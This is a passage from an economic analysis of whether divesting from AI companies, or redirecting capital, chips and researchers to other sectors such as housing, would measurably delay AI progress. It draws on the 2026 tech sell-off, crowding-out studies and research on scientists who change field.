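That explanation could apply equally to AI. But Teoh and colleagues also stressed that most of these companies did very little business in South Africa, so investors had little reason to value them less. AI is Anthropic's whole business and a large part of what Meta and Alphabet plan to spend. The apartheid result is therefore weaker evidence about AI companies than it seems.

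### What dearer capital does to AI spending

A higher cost of capital slows AI only if companies respond by buying less compute. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) studied how companies' environmental impact changes when their financing costs change. Lower financing costs barely changed companies that were already clean, while higher costs made polluting companies considerably more polluting. So financing costs affect what companies do, but not always in the way boycotters want.

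Hartzmark and Shue measured pollution, and a company can pollute more while growing more slowly, so their result doesn't imply that more expensive capital would speed up AI. It suggests looking at which projects a company drops when money is short. Cleaner production often needs investment that pays off slowly, and a company under financial pressure may put it off. An AI developer might likewise cut exploratory research, which would slow later progress, or safety research, which might not slow it.

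For chips and buildings, economists estimate the response from the user cost, which is what it costs to own equipment for a year:

user cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate)

If the interest rate is 8% and chips lose 25% of their value a year, owning $100 worth of chips costs $33 a year. At an interest rate of 9%, it costs $34, or 3% more. For $100 worth of buildings that lose 3% of their value a year, the same rise increases the cost from $11 to $12, or 9%. The economist Paul Krugman points out that this difference is one of the main reasons high interest rates have reduced AI spending so little, even as they have held back other borrowers.

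The drop in compute purchases depends on the elasticity, the percentage by which purchases change when the cost rises by 1%. If the elasticity is −1, companies buy 3% less compute when chips cost 3% more to own. That delays AI progress by slightly under a week, according to the delay rule from the growth models. If a data centre's value is 70% chips and 30% buildings, the extra percentage point of interest raises its cost by 3.8%, and the delay is seven to nine days.

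The boycott estimates lead to even shorter delays. A rise of 0.44 basis points would delay progress by around 40 minutes. The 1.6 percentage points from the ratings research would delay it by nine to eleven days, assuming the whole industry paid the higher rate and investors' disapproval caused all of the difference. Doubling the elasticity to −2 would roughly double these delays.

The user cost calculation assumes that a company can borrow as much as it likes at the going rate. But when lenders become worried enough, they refuse to lend at any rate they think the borrower could pay, and the company has to cancel its orders. The calculation leaves this out, so it probably works well for Microsoft but badly for a heavily indebted company that rents out chips.

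### The argument over AI divestment

In 2026, people worried about AI debated divestment on online forums. Those who thought it does little argued that a developer decides roughly how much money it needs and then looks for investors, so when one offers more, it takes less from the rest. An extra dollar from one investor would therefore raise the total by much less than a dollar, while getting the company a slightly better rate and saving it some effort. They also argued that a saver who holds an index fund doesn't perceptibly move share prices and could spend the gains on making AI safer.

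They also doubt that the fossil fuel example applies to AI. In their view, investors gave up oil and coal at about the time that cheap solar power and batteries let them do so without losing money. AI has no comparable substitute, so investors who leave have to accept lower returns, and few will.

People on the other side reply that investors copy one another. New money reassures other investors and lets the company borrow more, so withholding a dollar could reduce investment by more than a dollar. AI companies still make little or no profit and depend on optimism about the future. The longer investment stays low, the longer they take to earn enough to fund their own growth. An industry that looks unprofitable and unpopular is also easier to regulate, and the prospect of regulation discourages more investors. People who make this argument most want to persuade endowments and funds that supply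 new money.

The two sides disagree about how other investors interpret someone's decision to leave. The replacement share is close to 1 if other investors see a bargain and buy, but negative if they see a warning and leave too.

When an investor sells AI shares on ethical grounds, other investors have little reason to expect lower profits, so they should see the shares as a bargain. Berk and van Binsbergen's index results fit this. Other investors are more likely to sell too if the seller doubts that AI will be profitable. Money that moves to housing because investors expect better returns there could therefore reduce AI spending more than the same amount moved for ethical reasons.

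The political argument is harder to test. After a lecture by Welch on the apartheid study, a student campaigner told the Daily Bruin (2014) that divestment was a political tool and not an economic one, which is a fair reply to a study of share prices. The US imposed sanctions on South Africa in 1986, during the campaign, but that doesn't prove the campaign caused them. Welch said that even the sanctions had no significant effect on the South African stock market. A law could slow AI far more than a boycott could, but the diverted money would then matter only as far as it had helped to pass the law.

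### From their own cash to outside money

Until recently, investors had little direct influence over the largest AI spenders, which paid for data centres out of their own earnings. A column in The Irish Times (2026) reports figures from a paper by Stijn van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School on Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their capital spending was 38% of the cash from their operations in 2020 and 69% in 2025. On the companies' own forecasts, it will be 113% in 2026, or $93 billion more than their operations bring in.

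The five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than the record $542.9 billion in cash flow they generated, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Their spending had not exceeded their cash flow since 2011. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the gap grew to $31.8 billion in the latest quarter.

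The companies have also already cut most of their spending on share buybacks, which freed up money without touching their data centres. They spent $81.8 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 but only $13.6 billion in the same months of 2026, when Alphabet and Meta made none. Unless the companies build less, they will have to cover the next shortfall with dividend cuts, savings, new borrowing or new shares.

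Much of the new money comes from lenders the public knows little about. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that specialised developers, infrastructure funds and private equity firms increasingly build data centres and lease them to the big companies, and that bank loans and private credit supply much more of the finance than publicly rated debt does. A public boycott of AI shares would barely affect these lenders.

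### The autumn 2026 sell-off

Doubts about the returns on AI spending sent technology shares down sharply in late October. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together lost about $900 billion in market value on one Thursday, according to Business Standard. Alphabet fell 13% and accounted for more than half of the loss.

Investors were also reacting to weakness in the companies' older businesses. Growth in Alphabet's search revenue had slowed from 17% to 12% in one quarter, partly because its own AI answers were replacing the pages on which it sells advertisements. Amazon's retail business was weak too. In TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*, the economist Christopher Low says that when an older business earns less, the company has to borrow more for its data centres.

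All four companies nevertheless kept their spending plans for the year (The Business Times, *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*, 2026). Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion and Alphabet up to $205 billion.

In the same week, on 26 October, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion, after its shares had fallen 7% in one day following its results. *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI* reports that the company increased the total the next day and priced $25 billion of ordinary shares at $625, less than 1% below the last closing price. The lower share price didn't stop Meta from raising money, but the company had to sell 40 million shares instead of the roughly 37 million it would have needed at a price 7% higher, at existing shareholders' expense.

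Meta has not secured all of this money. It plans to sell $60 billion of the shares gradually, starting in 2027, so a further fall in the share price would affect those sales. The ordinary shares also bring in no cash at first, because Meta sold them through agreements that it can settle as late as November 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Launches $35B Stock Offering, Plans Another $60B Program In 2027* (2026).

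Some of the buyers also had a business reason to invest, because they sell equipment to Meta. Nvidia invested $3 billion and AMD $1 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta* (2026), and Meta has agreed to buy about $110 billion of equipment from the two companies. Suppliers like these can replace investors who leave as long as their own sales hold up, but they would be much less able to do so in a general slump in AI spending.

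Professional investors pulled back further in November. A Bank of America survey of fund managers, conducted between 6 and 12 November, found the largest monthly cut in technology holdings since 2006. The share of managers who held more technology stock than their benchmark, minus the share who held less, fell from 37% to 12%. CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (2026) reports that a record net 38% thought companies were investing too much. Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* reports that 52% expected at least one of the big AI cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, up from 30% in October.

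The managers had become less enthusiastic about technology, but more of them were still overweight in technology shares than underweight. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs remained optimistic about the market in 2027. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies that buy AI between May and July, before the sell-off, and none of them planned to cut their AI budget.

News coverage up to late November shows no cut by any of the four companies. Microsoft did spend less than planned in the third quarter, but only because a supplier was late. Nebius, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, raised its spending plan for 2026 from $20–25 billion to about $27 billion and expects to spend $40–45 billion in 2027. Its shares fell 25% in the two days after it announced these plans and a weaker revenue outlook, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is NBIS Down Nearly 5% Overnight?*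 (2026). Analysts have lowered their forecasts of AI spending, though Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that companies renting out chips still have customers lined up for years.

A few weeks are too short to judge, because companies order chips and buildings long in advance. An earlier fall in share prices gives a longer test. In February 2026 the same four companies lost $950 billion in value after reporting their results, when they planned to spend about $610 billion that year, according to The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* (2026). The loss didn't reverse their plans, which have since risen to $720–740 billion, though they might have risen further if investors had been happier.

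Companies that depend on debt are in a weaker position. Over three months, the extra interest lenders demand for the risk of default rose by 1.78 percentage points at Oracle and by 5.57 points at CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18% by 25 November.

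Chips cost 30% more to own at an interest rate of 18% than at 8%. If the price elasticity of demand for compute is −1, a company paying 18% would buy 23% less compute. If every developer paid 18%, AI progress would be delayed by nearly two months. Most developers pay far less, but labs that rent their compute would still be partly affected through higher rents or late data centres.

Anthropic delayed training its next models by at least six weeks in this period and gave safety as the reason. The delay was longer than any the user-cost calculation gives for one extra percentage point of interest, and it had nothing to do with investors withholding money.

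### Why companies may keep spending

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, offers an explanation for why spending has held up. It models AI companies as competing for a few dominant positions. When one company invests more, part of its expected gain comes from taking business that a rival would otherwise have won. This adds to the company's profit but doesn't benefit society overall, because the rival loses the same amount. Calibrated to company accounts and published deals, the model puts investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times that level when demand responds less to price.

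The simplest textbook version of such a contest shows what this means for diversion. Let n identical companies compete for a prize worth V, with each company's chance of winning equal to its share of all compute. If a unit of compute costs c, together they buy:

total compute = (V / c) × (n − 1) / n

With four companies, total spending comes to three-quarters of the value of the prize. If one company runs out of money and leaves, each of the other three has a better chance of winning and spends 19% more. The company that left had a quarter of the compute, but the total falls by only 11%, so its rivals replace 56% of what it withdrew. This can happen without new outside investors, as long as the rivals can still raise money.

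A rise in costs at one company has a similar result. If its compute becomes 30% more expensive and its rivals' doesn't, it buys 65% less, but total compute falls by only 7%. If compute becomes more expensive for everyone, no company gains an advantage, and each 1% rise in cost reduces total compute by about 1%. The elasticity in this contest is therefore −1, the same figure assumed in the user-cost example.

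The formula also shows why investors' beliefs about the prize could matter more than their ethics. Total compute is proportional to V, so if companies valued the prize 20% less, they would buy 20% less compute, which would delay progress by about a month and a half. No realistic boycott raises the cost of capital enough to do that. This is the best support for the argument that unprofitability builds up, but its proponents would have to show that divestment changes what companies themselves expect to earn.

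Real companies have a further reason not to cut AI spending first. Their share prices already include the profits investors expect from AI, so a cut could look like an admission that those profits won't come. A company with too much computing capacity can also rent it out rather than cut spending. SpaceX's xAI business agreed to share spare capacity with Anthropic, a frontier lab, for $1.25 billion a month, and Meta was developing a similar business in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Will Someone Finally Blink in the AI Spending War?*.

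The BIS model also shows how the race could end badly for companies that borrow to get ahead early, because they could struggle to repay their debts if revenue disappoints. If several have to sell their specialised chips at once, the price collapses and lenders lose money. One failure can spread because the companies own stakes in one another. Surviving labs could still use the existing chips, so the larger loss would be the new chips that nobody could afford to order.

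## Market data: which resources AI and other sectors compete for

AI companies compete with housebuilders, factories and other technology companies for loans, chips, electricity and skilled workers. During 2026 several economists tried to measure how much investment elsewhere the AI boom was displacing, an effect they call crowding out. Moving money into housing could slow AI if housebuilders used it to outbid AI companies for these resources. But most of the evidence comes from AI companies outbidding other buyers, which is a reason to doubt that the reverse would be easy.

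### How much other investment AI displaces

In August 2026, Jessica Rindels and David Mericle of Goldman Sachs estimated that US investment in AI would come to about $600 billion for the year, or 2% of GDP. They based the estimate mainly on the capital spending of the big cloud companies. They then checked it by comparing the profits of companies involved in the AI buildout with what analysts had projected in 2022, and separately by using official investment and trade data. Both checks gave just under $600 billion.

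Other totals differ widely because they count different things. *AI and the global economy*, a BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), puts US spending on data centres and factories for computing equipment at 0.8% of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that nearly $1.3 trillion, or about 4% of GDP, is going into AI infrastructure in the US this year, according to ERR's *WSJ*, an Estonian summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

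Rindels and Mericle found that AI displaces other investment in three ways. Companies that pay for AI cut back on other software and equipment. Builders move to data centres, where gross margins are more than twice as high as on non-technology projects. AI companies borrow so much that other companies pay more for loans. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* reports that this borrowing raised corporate borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and reduced non-AI investment by perhaps $10 billion, less than 2 cents for each dollar of AI investment.

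Rindels and Mericle took the 0.05 points from research on quantitative tightening, according to Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper. In quantitative tightening, a central bank reduces its bond holdings, which leaves private investors with more bonds to hold. New AI bonds have much the same effect. But the true effect could be larger than 0.05 points, because central banks mostly hold government bonds, and investors may want extra interest to hold so much debt from a few technology companies.

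Krugman thinks crowding out is already happening on a very large scale. He found that, as a share of GDP, business investment in information-processing equipment and software had risen since the start of 2023, while all other investment had fallen. During the technology boom of the 1990s, other investment rose too. He attributes the difference mainly to heavy foreign investment in the US in the 1990s, and finds no similar surge in today's balance-of-payments data.

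His chart can't show what caused the fall. Investment's share of GDP also drops when investment grows more slowly than the economy, so some of the decline may not involve any cancelled projects. An analyst quoted in Business Today found the same pattern and called it only "consistent with crowding out".

Construction has followed a similar course. IPM's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (2026) reports, from Stateline's analysis of Census Bureau figures, that data-centre construction grew by $48 billion from 2024 to August 2026, reaching $85 billion a year, while construction of new houses and apartments fell by $29 billion. According to Inc. Russia, data-centre construction had reached $96.5 billion a year by September, and spending on private housebuilding had dropped 5.5% in one month. Data centres probably didn't cause most of that drop, because it was so sudden,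 and Inc. Russia also points to mortgage rates, house prices and consumer demand.

AI and housing compete less for American workers than these figures might suggest, because US companies import most of their AI equipment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, simulated the buildout with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, and found that the buildout alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The buildout instead hurts housing largely through interest rates. The economy was already at full employment with inflation above target, and the Federal Reserve responds to extra demand by keeping rates higher, which discourages housebuilding.

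### Interest rates and loans

Economists disagree about how much AI has raised interest rates. Krugman considers it the main cause of the rise in long-term rates. According to Financial Express' *Who is paying for the AI race?*, a Goldman Sachs report also attributes the rise to government borrowing and inflation from energy prices. In *¿Está la IA desplazando a otras inversiones?*, Moyo adds that the American household saving rate has fallen from 3.8% to 3% since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

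Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, worked out what should happen to interest rates if AI companies are right to invest so much. Assuming that the companies' last dollar of investment just breaks even, they calculated that AI would have to become about 2.7 times more productive to justify the spending expected in 2027. They then assumed a 4% chance each year of another productivity jump of the same size.

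In their model, people who expect to be richer save less today, which raises the safe interest rate by about half a percentage point. Shares also become riskier because their value depends on whether the jumps happen, so the extra return investors want for holding them rises by about 3 percentage points.

Those figures are for a version of the model in which AI makes up the whole economy. If AI stays at 8% of output, as in the most cautious scenario, the safe rate rises by only 0.18 points and the extra return by 0.03. The results also depend heavily on the assumed level of risk aversion. In the all-AI economy, the safe rate rises by almost 2 points at the lowest level Wachter and Wachter tried and by less than 0.1 at the highest. They think both the all-AI and 8% versions understate the full effect, because neither includes the gradual rise in consumption after a jump.

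This increase comes from expectations of growth, not from AI companies using up a limited supply of loans. Investors who moved money from AI to housing would therefore not reverse the increase unless they also changed what people expect of AI.

Bond sales are more direct evidence of competition for loans. Aldasoro and colleagues report that AI companies raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. But sales by all non-financial companies grew from about $2.1 trillion to $3.0 trillion, so companies outside AI raised roughly $700 billion more in 2025 than in 2023. Some of that repaid old debts, but companies outside AI still seem to have been able to borrow.

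Competition has probably increased since then. ERR reports that AI's share of bond sales rose from about a tenth in 2025 to a fifth in 2026. Analysts at the rating agency Fitch warn that so much AI debt could make the wider bond market more volatile. If investors lose interest in AI bonds, other companies might have to pay more to borrow, even though AI companies would be borrowing less.

### Venture capital

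Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, and the money they put into AI might otherwise go to companies developing drugs or clean energy. AI companies received 65.4% of the value of US venture deals in 2025, according to Moyo, who worries that biotechnology and nanotechnology will run short of money. Al Bayan reports that Silicon Valley Bank put the share at around two-thirds for the twelve months to about August 2026.

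Each figure divides the money that went to AI companies by the total, so it depends on which companies count as AI. A startup that uses machine learning to find drugs could reasonably count as an AI company or a drug company. If it counts as AI, part of AI's share is money that already goes to drug discovery.

A growing share for AI also doesn't mean that other startups received less. Silicon Valley Bank found that venture investment had reached record levels because investors were afraid of missing the AI boom. Suppose total investment doubled from $100 billion to $200 billion while AI's share rose from one-third to two-thirds. Other startups would have received about $67 billion both times. If AI became less attractive, investors who came only for AI might leave venture capital instead of funding biotechnology.

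### Chips, electricity and workers

The evidence of displacement is much clearer for memory chips, which AI servers, computers, phones and cars all need. Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* that consumer memory prices rose by more than 170% in a year as AI companies outbid all other customers. Micron, a leading manufacturer, decided to leave the consumer memory business and focus on larger customers. By November 2026, some memory and storage parts cost more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to FactSet figures that ERR cites.

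Framework, a small computer maker, stopped producing its $50 and $125 memory cards because most customers wouldn't have paid what it needed to charge. The research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory to rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter. All these price comparisons reflect supply as well as demand. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute price pressure partly to slow investment by chipmakers, which has fallen far behind investment by the AI companies they supply.

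AI developers are short of computing power themselves. Thoelcke reports that prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips rose by 30–50% in one quarter at CoreWeave, and that Oracle renewed expiring contracts at 20% higher prices. Normally an old chip gets cheaper as better ones arrive, so developers must have been eager for any capacity they could get.

Electricity is harder to move between regions than chips. Data centres already used more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023, according to Wells. New supply also needs scarce equipment. Inc. Russia reports that delivery times for some high-voltage transformers grew from about a year to as much as 160 weeks in early 2026. Gas turbine makers could expand, but have been cautious because they don't know how long the boom will last.

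Skilled workers are scarce too. Moyo notes that the housebuilder Lennar and the lift maker Otis have reported that shortages of skilled labour and building capacity delay projects. In the Wall Street Journal's report, one employer in Northern Virginia complained that data centres there attract experienced workers by offering better pay and regular hours.

A housebuilder with more money might hire electricians who would otherwise have wired a data centre, while a drug company that uses machine learning would compete with AI labs for chips.

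### Other explanations for weak investment

Al Bayan gives more obvious reasons for other sectors to invest less. The government has ended some subsidies, companies don't know what tariffs they will face, and monetary policy is tight because of persistent inflation that AI didn't cause. The last reason overlaps with crowding out, though, because in Furman's account AI spending adds to the demand that the Federal Reserve is trying to restrain.

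Aldasoro and colleagues compared countries to see whether growth in business investment had displaced other investment. They split their sample at the median of a 2023 index of AI readiness. Among 14 advanced economies, business investment after late 2023 grew faster in the readier group. In a larger sample of 32 economies, the readier countries also had higher total investment relative to GDP. Total investment includes housing and public projects, so they concluded that business investment hadn't grown at the expense of those sectors.

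In *Online annex*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues say their index combines digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. A country that does well on all of these probably attracts plenty of investment with or without AI. Housing investment could also fall in one country while total investment rose.

Displacement across borders is a bigger problem for the comparison. If a saver in a less prepared country buys the bonds of an American data centre instead of lending to a local factory, total investment rises in the better prepared US and falls in the saver's country. This looks like evidence against crowding out, even though the data centre displaced the factory.

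The BIS result is therefore weak evidence against crowding out, and Krugman's chart is weak evidence for it. Memory prices and transformer delivery times are better evidence, because other buyers can see directly that AI companies are ahead of them in line.

### Why the effect may not work in reverse

AI companies get scarce memory chips because they offer more for them. A computer maker like Framework would have to outbid them, and its customers wouldn't pay enough to cover that. A little more money wouldn't change this unless Framework were willing to sell at a loss. A housing fund trying to draw builders away from data centres has a similar problem, because it has to match margins more than twice those on ordinary projects.

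The figures for loans suggest that the reverse effect is small. Suppose other sectors invested an extra $600 billion, and this raised borrowing costs by the same 0.05 percentage points that Goldman attributes to AI. On the earlier user-cost figures, a rise of one point cuts data-centre spending by about 3.8%, so a rise of 0.05 points would cut $600 billion of AI investment by about $1.1 billion, or 0.2 cents for each dollar the other sectors invested.

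AI's loss would be larger, but still small, if the supply of savings were completely fixed, because every extra dollar for one borrower would have to come from another. Wachter and Wachter project US private fixed investment of about $5.5 trillion in 2026, of which AI accounts for about $600 billion by Goldman's estimate. If a one-point rise in rates cuts the remaining $4.9 trillion by 6%, halfway between the earlier figures for chips and buildings, AI would lose about 7 cents of each dollar that went to a new borrower. The rest would come from factories, offices, other housing and other investment.

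These calculations apply when another sector borrows more from the general pool. An investor who deliberately takes a dollar out of AI at first reduces AI funding by the whole dollar. But AI companies would probably be willing to pay somewhat more to replace it, given the shortages and how much they already pay for chips and builders.

AI companies can outbid others only while they have money or can raise it. If AI shares fell much more than they did in autumn 2026, or lenders refused to fund data centres, builders might return to housing even if housebuilders paid no more. The diversion would then have some effect on AI, but mainly because AI's finances had already weakened.

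### What happens when AI buyers want fewer chips

If some AI developers lose funding, they order fewer chips and the price falls. The lower price attracts other buyers, but it also gives chipmakers less reason to produce. The change in quantity depends on the demand elasticity (the one from the user-cost example, without its minus sign) and the supply elasticity (the percentage by which production rises when the price rises by 1%).

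Suppose buyers want x% fewer chips at any given price. If the price falls by p%, production falls by p times the supply elasticity. Purchases fall by x%, less the p times the demand elasticity that the lower price brings back. Setting the two falls equal gives:

fall in quantity = x × supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The table shows what happens when demand falls by 10% and the demand elasticity is 1. The supply elasticities are illustrative. The last column uses the delay rule from the growth models and assumes that compute stays lower by the same percentage as chip sales.

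| Supply elasticity | Fall in price | Fall in quantity | Delay to AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 8.3% | 1.7% | 3–4 days |
| 2 | 3.3% | 6.7% | about 2 weeks |

The lower elasticity fits the short run, because chipmakers have already built their factories and would rather sell chips at a slightly lower price than leave the machines idle. Other buyers therefore buy 83% of what the first group gave up. They do so because chips are cheaper, so no new investor has to share the first group's enthusiasm for AI.

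Over several years the higher elasticity is more plausible, because chipmakers can build fewer factories if they expect less demand. Other buyers then replace only a third of the loss. Doubts about future demand are already limiting the supply of turbines. A diversion that people expect to last should therefore slow AI more than one of the same size that looks temporary.

In late 2026 the short-run effect could be close to zero. The formula assumes that prices adjust until nobody is waiting to buy, but CoreWeave's chief executive said the company was largely sold out through 2027. According to Thoelcke, he also told Jim Cramer that customers wanted ten times as much capacity for 2027 as CoreWeave could offer. If a tenth of those customers left, CoreWeave could still sell all its capacity. Some customers are probably waiting at several suppliers, so true demand is likely less than ten times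 supply.

The formula covers all buyers of AI chips together, including companies that only run existing models. If a frontier lab gives up 1,000 chips and another company uses them to answer customer-service calls, the number of chips in use stays the same, but frontier research has less compute. The delays in the table assume that research keeps its usual share.

If AI companies bid less for memory, their purchases would fall by more than total production would. Computer makers and car suppliers would buy some of the memory that AI companies gave up, and manufacturers that have moved capacity to AI parts could move some of it back. Other sectors could therefore take memory from AI fairly quickly.

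### A test from energy research

Energy research offers a closer test of whether spending more on one field takes money from an unrelated one. *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?* (Popp and Newell, 2009) examines whether new clean energy research would displace other research. It compares total company research in each US industry with private energy research across the whole economy, allowing for the industry's size, its past research and government funding. The main sample covers 16 industries from 1983 to 1997, and a smaller one goes back to 1973 to include the energy crises.

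In industries that did little energy research, more energy research elsewhere had no measurable effect on research spending. The results were ambiguous for industries that did a lot. Their total research spending didn't rise by a full dollar for each extra dollar of energy research in the economy. That could mean companies cut other projects, but a smaller rise was to be expected anyway because each industry did only part of the energy research.

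Popp and Newell then studied individual companies, using patents as a stand-in for research because companies don't publish their research spending by field. Their data covered 31 companies with alternative-energy patents and 13 with patents on cleaner cars, from 1970 to 1999. At the alternative-energy companies, each additional energy patent was associated with about one fewer patent of another kind. They found no such relationship at the car companies.

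The one-for-one result is uncertain. Energy prices can change both kinds of research, so Popp and Newell used other variables, called instruments, to try to isolate the effect of energy patents. Some of these instruments were weak, and the result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The sample of car companies was also too small to rule out displacement among them.

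The companies may also have had enough money for both kinds of research. In a plain-language summary, Popp explains that patents on refining and drilling tended to be less common when alternative-energy patents were more common. He attributes this to companies pursuing profits as clean energy became more valuable relative to fossil fuels. An oil company might then drop a drilling project even if it could afford to keep it.

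The industry result suggests that extra research in an unrelated sector usually doesn't take money from AI labs. If a government funds more research on building materials, for example, little of that money would otherwise have gone to training AI models, so the diverted amount D is much smaller than the new spending.

The company result suggests that spending is more likely to displace other spending within a single budget. Goldman similarly found that AI spending displaces other technology spending at the companies that pay for it. A cloud company that puts $10 billion into something other than AI would therefore probably take more from AI than a housing fund that raises $10 billion from the public.

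US energy research funding was also only about $5 billion a year when Popp wrote his summary, less than 1% of Goldman's figure for AI investment in 2026. An economy can absorb a few billion dollars of new research without noticeable effects on other sectors. Moving hundreds of billions out of AI would be a much larger change than any that Popp and Newell observed.

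## Studies of scientists who change field, and AI talent

An investor can move money from AI to housing in an afternoon, but a machine-learning researcher who wants to leave has to find a new employer, learn a new subject and perhaps accept lower pay. Meanwhile, the lab can make a better offer or hire a replacement. Economists have studied these obstacles among scientists in defence, medicine and mathematics.

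### Pay and the supply of researchers

When a government spends more on research, some of the money hires extra scientists and some only raises the pay of existing ones. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage survey data to estimate how much went to raises. Salaries make up most research spending, and few people can retrain as physicists when the pay improves, so a significant part of the extra federal money went into higher wages, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such spending produces may be 30–50% too high.

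If so, only 67–77% of the estimated increase is real research. A cut in funding should also remove less research than the usual estimates imply, because scientists with few other options would accept lower pay. This wage effect is probably smaller at AI developers, which spend more on compute than on salaries.

Losing people is different from losing money. Suppose 10% of AI researchers decide that, at current pay, they would rather work on new drugs. The labs offer more, which persuades some to stay and attracts a few newcomers. Applying the reasoning behind the chip formula to a fall in supply gives:

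fall in researchers = x × demand elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Here x is the percentage of researchers who would leave at current pay, and the two elasticities measure how the supply of researchers and the labs' demand for them respond to pay. The table uses a demand elasticity of 1 and compares this case with one where labs lose funding and want 10% fewer researchers at current pay.

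| Supply elasticity | Fall in researchers if labs lose funding | Fall in researchers if people want to leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 3.3% |

The elasticities are illustrative, but the lower one is closer to what Goolsbee found. When few other people can do the work, withdrawing money mostly lowers pay, while persuading people to leave shrinks the workforce.

Goolsbee also found that companies without government contracts had to pay more for scientists and engineers, so they did less research. A drug company that hires many machine-learning engineers could similarly raise costs at AI labs, even if it hires nobody from them. This only happens if both employers want the same skills. According to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a journalist's account of Goolsbee's research, electrical and mechanical engineers also gained from defence spending, while civil and chemical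 engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not. Moving money into housing would probably raise pay for civil engineers and builders but barely affect pay for AI researchers.

### The cost of changing direction

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes holds grant competitions that set aside $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies, based on how much each one offered, how closely its topic matched each scientist's past work, and who applied.

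How closely a topic matched a scientist's past work mattered far more than the money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million in funding to make a 30% change in direction, more than any common NIH grant provides. In an earlier version of the research, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that even a qualitatively small change of one standard deviation would take four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

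Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their work moved closer to the topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

These sums are grants, which pay for a laboratory's staff and equipment, rather than salaries. The scientists in the study could also change topic without changing employer, so leaving an AI lab for a drug company could be harder. But it could be easier if a machine-learning researcher can keep using the same methods.

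Still, $4 million a person gives a rough idea of the cost. In the hypothetical lab of 4,000 people that Greenblatt and Lifland described, moving 10% of the staff would cost $1.6 billion. Under the delay rule from the growth models, this would delay the lab's progress by five to nine days, even if the lab replaced nobody.

Generous offers may attract more productive researchers, though. Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that the higher productivity of the scientists who pursue targeted research may more than offset its extra cost. If the same happened in AI, labs would lose a larger share of their research output than of their staff.

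Because scientists prefer topics close to their own, AI researchers should move more readily to companies that apply machine learning than to unrelated industries. But those companies are also likely to send more money and knowledge back to AI. So the easiest moves to bring about are probably among those that slow AI least.

Researchers who change field also lose time. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) studied American mathematicians after the collapse of the Soviet Union, when more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated and about a third of them settled in the US. Many Americans then moved away from the fields the Soviets specialised in. Before the influx, mathematicians trained in those fields took about nine months between papers within them, but 2.3 years to produce their first paper outside them. After the influx, the first paper outside took 5.1 years.

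Mathematicians moving into the Soviet-dominated fields also took longer after 1992, so the influx may not explain the whole increase. After allowing for differences between individuals and between years, Borjas and Doran found that people leaving those fields were delayed about a year longer than people entering them. They suggest this was because many people were trying to leave one narrow area at once. If thousands of AI researchers switched to drug discovery in the same year, each might take longer to become useful than someone who moved alone.

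The new work can also be of lower quality. Hill and colleagues describe a "pivot penalty", in which scientists' research has less impact the further they move from their past work. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the data but raises other possible explanations, including changes in what journals prefer and delays before rewards arrive. It also suggests that the research pays too little attention to the benefits of changing direction.

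The drug company that hires the AI researcher bears most of this penalty. But an AI lab that replaces the researcher with a physicist would face it too, so hiring from outside the field may not fully make up for the loss.

### Who fills the empty places

Before 1992, Soviet and American mathematicians had little contact and specialised in different subjects. The Soviets published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. When Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the US, some Americans suddenly had many new competitors and others had almost none. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compares the two groups.

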